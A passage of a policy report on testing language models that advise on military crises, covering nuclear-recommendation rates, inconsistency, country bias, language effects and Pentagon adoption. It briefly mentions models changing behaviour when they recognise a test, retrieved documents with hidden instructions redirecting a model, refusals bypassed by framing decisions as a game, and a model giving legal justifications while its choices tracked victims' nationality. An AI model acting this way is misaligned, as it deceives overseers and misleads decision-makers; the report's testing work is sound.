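An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For escalation, the calculation counts a conventional threat and a conventional attack as the same answer, and likewise the two nuclear options. α is misleading when nearly every answer is the same. DeepSeek gave five matching answers on almost every proliferation prompt, but its α was about 0 because chance alone would also produce almost perfect agreement.

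Some of the disagreement could come from the order of the options, which differed across the five runs. This is a concern for arms control, where Llama chose whichever option was listed second 65% of the time. In escalation, every model chose each of the five positions between 16% and 23% of the time, so a preference for certain positions can explain little of the disagreement. The models also ran at a temperature of 1, which makes their answers vary.

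Gemini was the most consistent model in escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee safety. Asking DeepSeek the same question again would often reveal a problem, because 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where other runs gave a non-nuclear answer. Gemini usually repeats its answer, and a user may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

### Inconsistency in written advice

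A real adviser writes its recommendations, which are harder to compare than multiple-choice answers. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five earlier models to advise the US president in a slightly modified version of Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan crisis. In each simulation, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs.

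The comparison used BERTScore, which represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, then matches it with the most similar one in the other text. The inconsistency score is 1 minus this similarity. To interpret the scores, the researchers altered sample texts on other subjects. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They took 0.25 as the threshold for at least some difference in meaning.

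All five models scored above that point. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The OpenAI models still scored above 0.25 at a temperature of 0.2. For most of them, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning at a temperature of 0 produced about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2 did.

The inconsistency score doesn't measure whether the differences between answers would matter to a president. Shrivastava and colleagues print two GPT-4 answers with a high score of 0.73. Both recommend going to the United Nations and strengthening the naval task force. One also advises withdrawing a damaged destroyer, and the other setting up a hotline and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons. These are different plans, but both try to avoid a fight. The nuclear benchmark's answers are less realistic, but they show when a model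 crosses from one level of force to another.

### How advice changes with the country

The acting state is the country whose decision the model recommends. Changing it had a larger effect on the nuclear-option rate than any other change to the prompt:

| Acting state | Average across models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 6% to 13% |
| India | 11% | 6% to 16% |
| Israel | 11% | 7% to 18% |
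| China | 12% | 6% to 20% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 8% to 22% |
| France | 17% | 9% to 27% |
| Russia | 17% | 11% to 28% |
| Pakistan | 20% | 9% to 35% |
| North Korea | 31% | 14% to 55% |

Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often to North Korea. Claude recommended them slightly more often to Pakistan and France than to North Korea. GLM's rate was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States.

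These differences could reflect bias, but some could reflect the countries' real strategies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack by a stronger neighbour, so an adviser that knows its doctrine should suggest nuclear threats more often. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and 25% of the responses that advised China in the "None of the above" test mentioned this pledge. Israel's non-proliferation results also fit its history of bombing reactors in Iraq and Syria. The models recommended strong intervention against another state's nuclear programme 22% of the time when advising Israel, compared with 9% when advising the United States.

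Doctrine alone doesn't explain the low rate for the United States, which has made no such pledge. Military strength might, since a country with powerful conventional forces has less need for nuclear threats. The earlier benchmark's results are consistent with this. When the only choices were force and restraint, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, and no model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. But that study used older models and different scenarios, and the nuclear benchmark doesn't report conventional force separately for each country. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* warns that the earlier pattern could push Western analysts towards aggressive options.

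Even an accurate picture of a state's doctrine can lead to bad advice. A model may advise North Korea to make a nuclear threat because it predicts that North Korea would make one. That prediction would help an American analyst who wants to know what to expect, but the prompt asked what North Korea should do. The benchmark can't distinguish a model that has worked out North Korea's best option from one that has chosen the option that fits North Korea's reputation.

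The opponents may also account for part of the gap between 31% and 10%, because each state's average covers a different set of them. For example, North Korea can face the United States, which can't face itself. Jensen and colleagues avoided this problem in their significance tests by comparing prompts with the same opponent, and they still found differences for every model.

*Geopolitical alignment* (2026) comes closer to isolating bias because it keeps a policy the same and changes only which foreign actor supports it. Gemini rated policies much lower when certain actors supported them, even economic policies.

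Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, describes a more striking case with newer models, though it comes from one person's small, informal experiment. Despite the title, the strike in this case is conventional. A country can save 1,000 of its civilians only by destroying a missile battery, and the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 0 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when they were French and 27 when they were Chinese. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, but never when it led China against the United States.

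Sonnet 5.5 defended both choices with arguments about the laws and ethics of war and never mentioned nationality as a reason. A reader who saw only one of the answers couldn't detect the pattern. Doctrine doesn't explain the first result well, because only the victims' nationality changed. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and didn't appear in Opus 5.5, so it isn't a general trait of Claude models. A different wording might also change it.

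### No human answers to compare

Jensen and colleagues didn't test their nuclear scenarios on people, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a large and varied group. A nuclear-option rate of 23% might therefore be reckless or close to what experts would recommend. The human comparison by Lamparth and colleagues can't settle this, because their scenario had no nuclear options.

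Consistency is even harder to compare between experts and models. An expert who answers the same question five times will remember the earlier answers, while a model won't if each run starts a new conversation. Researchers could instead measure how often different experts agree, but disagreement among people with different views is not the same as one adviser contradicting itself.

### Pressure, goals and language

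Jensen and colleagues also tested whether pressure in the prompt changed the advice. They added one sentence describing the situation as a threat to the state's survival and a second mentioning a possible strategic nuclear strike. The two sentences together raised the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly, by 5.4 points. The survival sentence never appeared alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

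A different set-up had a far larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise an invented country, Alpha, on the last turn of a board game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and its opponent couldn't retaliate. The prompt didn't mention civilians and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. In the English version, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in every run, even when Alpha was already certain to win. In the nuclear benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also in both studies, and their rates of nuclear use were below 2% in the benchmark and between 53% and 100% in the English game.

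The tasks differ in too many ways to identify one cause. The game explicitly instructed models to win, ruled out retaliation and used imaginary countries. Touchent also set GPT-5.2 and Gemini to low reasoning effort. But the contrast shows that a model with a low rate of nuclear use in the benchmark may still recommend it elsewhere.

Touchent's main question was whether language matters. The table shows how often three of the models launched, based on 30 runs for each figure.

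| Model | Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | tied | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

The Claude models were more restrained in Japanese, especially when Alpha didn't need to strike. Gemini launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was winning, but always launched in French and Portuguese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

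Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in, to separate the effect of the reasoning language from that of the prompt language. With an English prompt and Alpha winning, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. The reasoning language therefore had the larger effect. But the instruction itself also had an effect, since telling Sonnet to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%.

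Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries associations from the atomic bombings. When Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often wrote about moral costs and millions of lives, neither of which appeared in the prompt. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Only one of 8,646 written explanations contained the Japanese name for Hiroshima, and French had the same effect on Sonnet when Alpha was winning. Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes held back in English, became no more cautious in Japanese.

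If Touchent had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only in English, the results would have understated how often it launches when prompted in French. The nuclear benchmark used only English prompts, so its rates may not apply to a government that works in another language.

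## Testing models before they advise on defence

Payne writes that language models may come to influence how commanders select targets, assess the risk of escalation and communicate in a crisis, though nobody proposes letting the models make nuclear decisions. Armed forces already use models for some of their work. The main crisis games and benchmarks tested models on researchers' prompts, without the documents and tools that a military staff would add, so a government would need to test a model further before relying on its advice.

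### Where armed forces use models

In December 2025, the US Department of Defense announced GenAI.mil, a portal to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). The portal first offered Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31. All three models may handle sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The department expects staff to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

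Models have also supported combat operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Claude in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Staff used the model through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The paper doesn't name the version of Claude.

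Ranking targets is a narrower task than advising a government on whether to escalate, but its pace shows how little time staff may have to check a model's work. Checking 1,000 targets in a day, with one person spending half an hour on each, would take 21 people working around the clock.

The department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, when the campaign began. Anthropic wanted contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department demanded access for any lawful purpose. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove the company's products. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that this was illegal, but the dispute was still going on in October. In May, the department agreed with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their models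 on its classified networks.

Other armed forces are moving in the same direction. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own Maven Smart System was fully operational, after extensive testing across its operational command. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO headquarters had used the system in exercises to follow events and support decisions. China's military has been looking to integrate language models into its command and intelligence systems, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

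### What American rules require

The Department of Defense calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". It adopted ethical principles in 2020 and in 2022 listed 64 tasks for carrying them out. A strategy issued in January 2026 put more emphasis on speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's auditor, reports that under this strategy, Responsible AI includes using models free of company restrictions that may limit lawful military uses. The department's own tests would then have to catch problems that those restrictions might have prevented.

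The office that oversees Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, when the department counted 378 uses of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks remained incomplete in April 2026 and that the working council on Responsible AI had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO recommended that the office address its staffing needs and define the council's roles and how often it meets.

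GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The ten systems were selected from 378, so we can't tell from these answers how common the gaps are.

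Other rules push for faster adoption. Kane and Chaudhry explain that the January strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a board that can waive testing requirements not set by legislation. In June, a presidential memorandum made assurance (ensuring that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful) one of its four pillars, but it named no office and directed no funding for this work.

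Since October 20, buyers have had to get enough information from contractors to judge whether a language model is truthful and ideologically neutral, as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The truthfulness standard includes acknowledging uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory, which would help an intelligence analyst. But a model could meet both standards and still give inconsistent advice on the use of force.

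A Senate bill from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand would require more reporting from companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, lists the main duties:

- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that they are material
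- certify at least every 90 days that earlier information is still accurate

The companies would also have to disclose cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. This would tell the department about problems the companies had already found, but not those that appear only when the department's staff add instructions and documents. In June, Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill on the department's use of AI, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026).

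These accounts of current and proposed rules mention no requirement to test how readily a model recommends force or how much its advice varies. Such tests would need expertise that government buyers often lack. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some federal officials said they had difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals.

### Testing the system that staff will use

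Staff get advice from a configured system, which is a model together with its instructions, documents and tools. The instructions can matter a great deal. Adding one sentence about maximising points turned two cooperative models into constant defectors. GenAI.mil's version of ChatGPT lets users add files and build custom versions, so two offices could use the same model and get different advice.

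Documents can also carry hidden instructions. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) describes demonstrations in which a system retrieved text that redirected the model reading it. An adversary could try to plant such text in a source that military staff are likely to search.

A tester can measure these effects by running the same scenarios on the model alone and on the full system, and comparing how often each recommends force. The tester can then plant a false report or a hidden instruction among the documents and rerun the scenarios. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a result from one set of tools, incentives and test conditions may not hold for another.

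A model's refusal isn't enough to show that it is safe. Touchent found that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Tests should therefore use the kinds of requests for advice that staff would make, such as comparing options or drafting a briefing. Realistic requests may also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

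### How many runs a rare event needs

A system might recommend nuclear use so rarely that a short test misses it. If it does so with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no such recommendation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above this bound, the test would produce at least one nuclear recommendation more than 95% of the time.

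| Rate to rule out | Runs needed if no nuclear recommendation appears | Runs needed if one appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

The acceptable rate depends on how often staff will use the system. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a headquarters that asks 50 relevant questions a day should expect a nuclear recommendation about every 200 days. Testing also takes more runs if some recommendations go undetected. If a program checks the answers and misses one nuclear recommendation in ten, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 33,300 runs in which it detects none.

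The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and repeating a few scenarios violates that assumption. Suppose that one in 50 of the situations staff might face always leads the system to recommend nuclear use, and the others never do, so the true rate is 2%. A tester who picks 30 situations at random and runs each one 1,000 times has a 55% chance of picking none of the dangerous ones (0.98³⁰). If none are picked, the test will produce 30,000 runs with no nuclear recommendation and an apparent upper bound of 1 in 10,000, although the true rate is 200 times higher.

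For this kind of failure, the bound depends on the number of scenarios, so 30 scenarios without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a nuclear-use rate of 0% across thousands of responses, but the responses came from variations on 76 escalation scenarios. If each scenario counts once, the upper bound is about 4%, assuming the 76 scenarios are typical of the situations a government would face.

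A test for rare events therefore needs thousands of different situations, each run once or a few times. Testers could draw them from past exercises and from questions that staff ask. Changing only the names of the countries produces more prompts, but they share most of their content and may miss the same failures.

Repeated runs of one scenario are still useful for measuring run-to-run agreement.

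### Which changes should alter the advice

Some details of a prompt should make no difference to the recommendation, while others should change it in a way that experts can defend. Testers can vary one detail at a time:

| What changes | What should happen | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the same facts, or order of the options | advice stays the same | disagreement beyond that between identical prompts |
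| Language | advice stays the same | difference in how often each version leads to force |
| Name of the acting state, with the same forces, doctrine and opponent | advice stays the same | gap between the names |
| Stated goal | advice changes about as much as experts' advice does | rate of force under each goal |

A model often gives different recommendations when the same prompt is repeated, so the variation between identical prompts is the baseline for measuring the effect of wording. If two runs of the same prompt give different recommendations 20% of the time, and two differently worded prompts do so 22% of the time, the wording has little effect. A few runs won't reveal moderate effects. For an 80% chance of detecting that a new wording raises the rate at which a model recommends force from 10% to 15%, a tester needs about 680 runs of each version.

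The language test could follow the design of Touchent's experiment. All the models received the same history of a ten-round game and chose only the last move, so differences between languages couldn't result from earlier choices. For a military test, bilingual experts would first need to confirm that the translations are equally urgent and precise.

Differences between states are harder to judge, because some may reflect real forces and doctrine. To separate these from bias, a tester could describe North Korea's forces, doctrine and situation twice, once under its own name and once under an invented one. If the model chooses the nuclear option in 30% of runs with the real name and 15% with the invented one, half of the 30% comes from the name. An invented name may also lead the model to treat the scenario as less real, so the tester should run the same comparison for other states.

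Experts should write down which differences doctrine justifies before they see the results. Otherwise, they could find a reason for almost any gap.

Real staff will usually have a goal, so a test without one could be misleading. League and Dawson saw nuclear use only after they told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Testers could compare that instruction with others, such as holding territory, avoiding civilian deaths or ending the crisis quickly. A model's advice should change to serve the commander's stated goal, but an ordinary instruction to succeed should not lead it to recommend extreme force.

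### Experts on the same scenarios

Testers need human answers to judge whether a model recommends nuclear threats too often. Lamparth and colleagues have shown that a large expert comparison is possible, but their 214 experts played in 48 teams, which limits precision. If half the teams choose an action, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 214 individual answers. A future study could collect individual answers before the team discussions.

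The experts would need the same documents, goal and time limit as the system. A second group could then rate all the recommendations without knowing which came from people. Agreement with the experts wouldn't prove that the system's advice is good, since experts disagree with each other and have little experience of nuclear crises. The comparison would at least show which recommendations differ sharply from the experts' and so need an explanation.

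Wargames may also give a distorted picture of human judgement. League and Dawson warn that these games push people towards action in a way that real life doesn't. A model that matched human players could therefore still be more aggressive than those players would be in office.

Experts can also judge the quality of a plan. *MA-Bench* (2026) breaks the assessment of military planning into yes-or-no criteria, each with a reference to US military doctrine, and has separate severity rules for critical omissions and harmful proposals. According to the paper, earlier studies of models in military decisions focused more on behaviour than on competence. Models need to be tested on both, because a plan can follow doctrine closely and still lead to an unnecessary war.

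### Whether advice improves staff decisions

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began to plan a response. The report was false, and its writers had used AI to produce it, according to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (2026).

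Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, uses the incident to argue that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough. People eventually stopped the operation, so human review had some value, but the claim had already led to military planning. The story rests on unnamed sources, and a single case can't show how often staff accept false AI reports or whether they would have caught a human analyst's mistake sooner.

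There are general reasons to expect trouble. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that these systems' recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure and that the systems narrow the choices before a person sees them. Research summarised in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) shows that people rely on a system more when checking its work takes more time or effort. In a crisis, the main obstacle to checking is mostly a lack of time.

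Only a trial with staff can show whether a system's advice helps them. Researchers could randomly assign teams to work without the system, with its ordinary advice or with advice that contains a planted error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision to AI. Researchers can measure acceptance of incorrect output by comparing how often the planted error appears in the work of teams that received it and teams that worked alone. They should also record how often people reject good advice.

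An average can hide the damage. In this invented example, the system is right in 90% of cases:

| Correct decisions | When the system is right | When the system is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Staff with the system | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |

The system improves decisions overall, but when it is wrong, staff make the right decision less than half as often as they would without it. If those cases include false warnings of an attack, the system could raise the risk of war even while improving decisions on average. Researchers should report results separately for the mistakes that matter most.

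Trials could also compare ways to reduce overreliance, such as asking staff to write down their own judgement before they see the system's. Questionnaires about trust are a weaker measure, because staff can trust an untrustworthy system. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) recommends combining these questionnaires with checks on how well a system expresses uncertainty, follows instructions and grounds its reasoning in sources.

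Some possible harms would take longer to appear. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop judgement through practice and lose it when they defer to machines. They also worry that reliance on shared models will make commanders think alike. Their argument is theoretical, but researchers could test part of it by having officers work with a system for several months and then decide new cases without it.

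### Testing again after every update

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the last one, as the fall in cooperation among OpenAI's Mini models showed. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* therefore recommends that any guarantee about a system should specify which model version it covers. A change to the instructions, documents or tools also requires new tests, because it creates a different configured system.

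The 30-day adoption rule leaves enough time for the automated tests. If each run takes a minute and a tester can do 100 at once, 30,000 runs take five hours. Expert comparisons and staff trials take much longer because testers have to find qualified people and schedule their time.

One solution would be to run the automated tests on every update and repeat the staff trials whenever the results move beyond a preset limit. Staff would keep using the old version until the new one passed. This would still miss some changes, since an update could make bad advice more persuasive without making it more frequent. Small staff trials at regular intervals would help catch such changes.

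Outsiders also need to be able to check the results. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends records for each version, open test methods and independent access where possible. Testers could publish their methods but keep some scenarios secret, so that developers can't train a model on the answers.

### Putting the evidence in a safety case

Test results don't establish whether a system is safe enough for a particular job. Matlin and Riedl therefore want an auditable safety case before any wargame that uses language models informs planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response. A reviewer should be able to trace each claim in the safety case to its evidence.

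A useful safety claim would name the configured system, the model version, the headquarters and the task, and set a limit, such as fewer than one unjustified nuclear recommendation in 10,000 requests. Without these details, a claim that "the model is safe" would be too vague to check. The safety case would also list the changes that make it invalid, including any update to the model.

Officials should decide how much risk is acceptable before they see the test results. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have replaced traditional safety methods with loosely defined alternatives, and that models in defence should meet established risk thresholds like other safety-critical systems. That standard is harder to apply to advice than to hardware, because experts may not agree that a nuclear threat was unjustified, while engineers can usually agree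 that a brake has failed. A safety case for a model that gives advice would therefore need to explain who judges its recommendations and how they settle disagreements.

The official who approves the system also has to understand the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes tests for this, such as asking the official to explain the argument without help, look for a planted error, or predict which claims would weaken after a model update.

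Matlin and Riedl are especially concerned about open-ended wargames, in which a model may play the leaders, decide what happens after each move and summarise the lessons. They name five ways such games can fail. The examples here illustrate those failures, and some come from other studies.

| Failure mode | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials cite a model's game as independent support for a plan they had already chosen. |
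| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can tell why the model that acts as umpire ruled that an attack succeeded. |
| Role collapse | Players told to be pacifists or sociopaths make much the same choices, as in Lamparth and colleagues' study. |
| Escalation through adjudication | The umpire exaggerates a threat, and the players respond to the exaggeration. |
| Failure of strategic imagination | Every game follows a familiar script, as when League and Dawson's models always had France invade Russia. |

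A benchmark of single decisions would miss most of these problems, because it has no umpire and no sequence of moves. Matlin and Riedl conclude that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety for open-ended games.

### Using wargames to find failures

League and Dawson want models in wargames now. They expect AI to inform national security decisions at every level, so a game that leaves it out would no longer represent how governments decide. Putting a model beside human players would show how a staff works with it under stress. Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* similarly argues for identifying where AI could dangerously influence human nuclear decisions.

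Matlin and Riedl also support open-ended wargames as stress tests for models that influence decisions, but they object to using the outcome to guide policy without a safety case. League and Dawson also doubt the evidence that wargames currently provide. They write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control runs and didn't adequately measure statistical significance.

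The two sides could still disagree about how to use the lessons. If a headquarters changes its crisis procedures after watching staff use a model in a game, the game has informed planning, so Matlin and Riedl would require a safety case for it. League and Dawson would first want controlled games to calibrate both the models and the games. Those controlled games could supply some of the evidence for the safety case.

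Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in War on the Rocks that games played only by models can help researchers understand the models but offer little insight into a nuclear conflict controlled by people. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that a model could capture how strange people are, even if it could mirror their decisions in a wargame.

If officers in a wargame followed a system's dangerous advice even once, that would be a good reason to delay its use. A game in which nothing goes wrong is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because it is only one trial.
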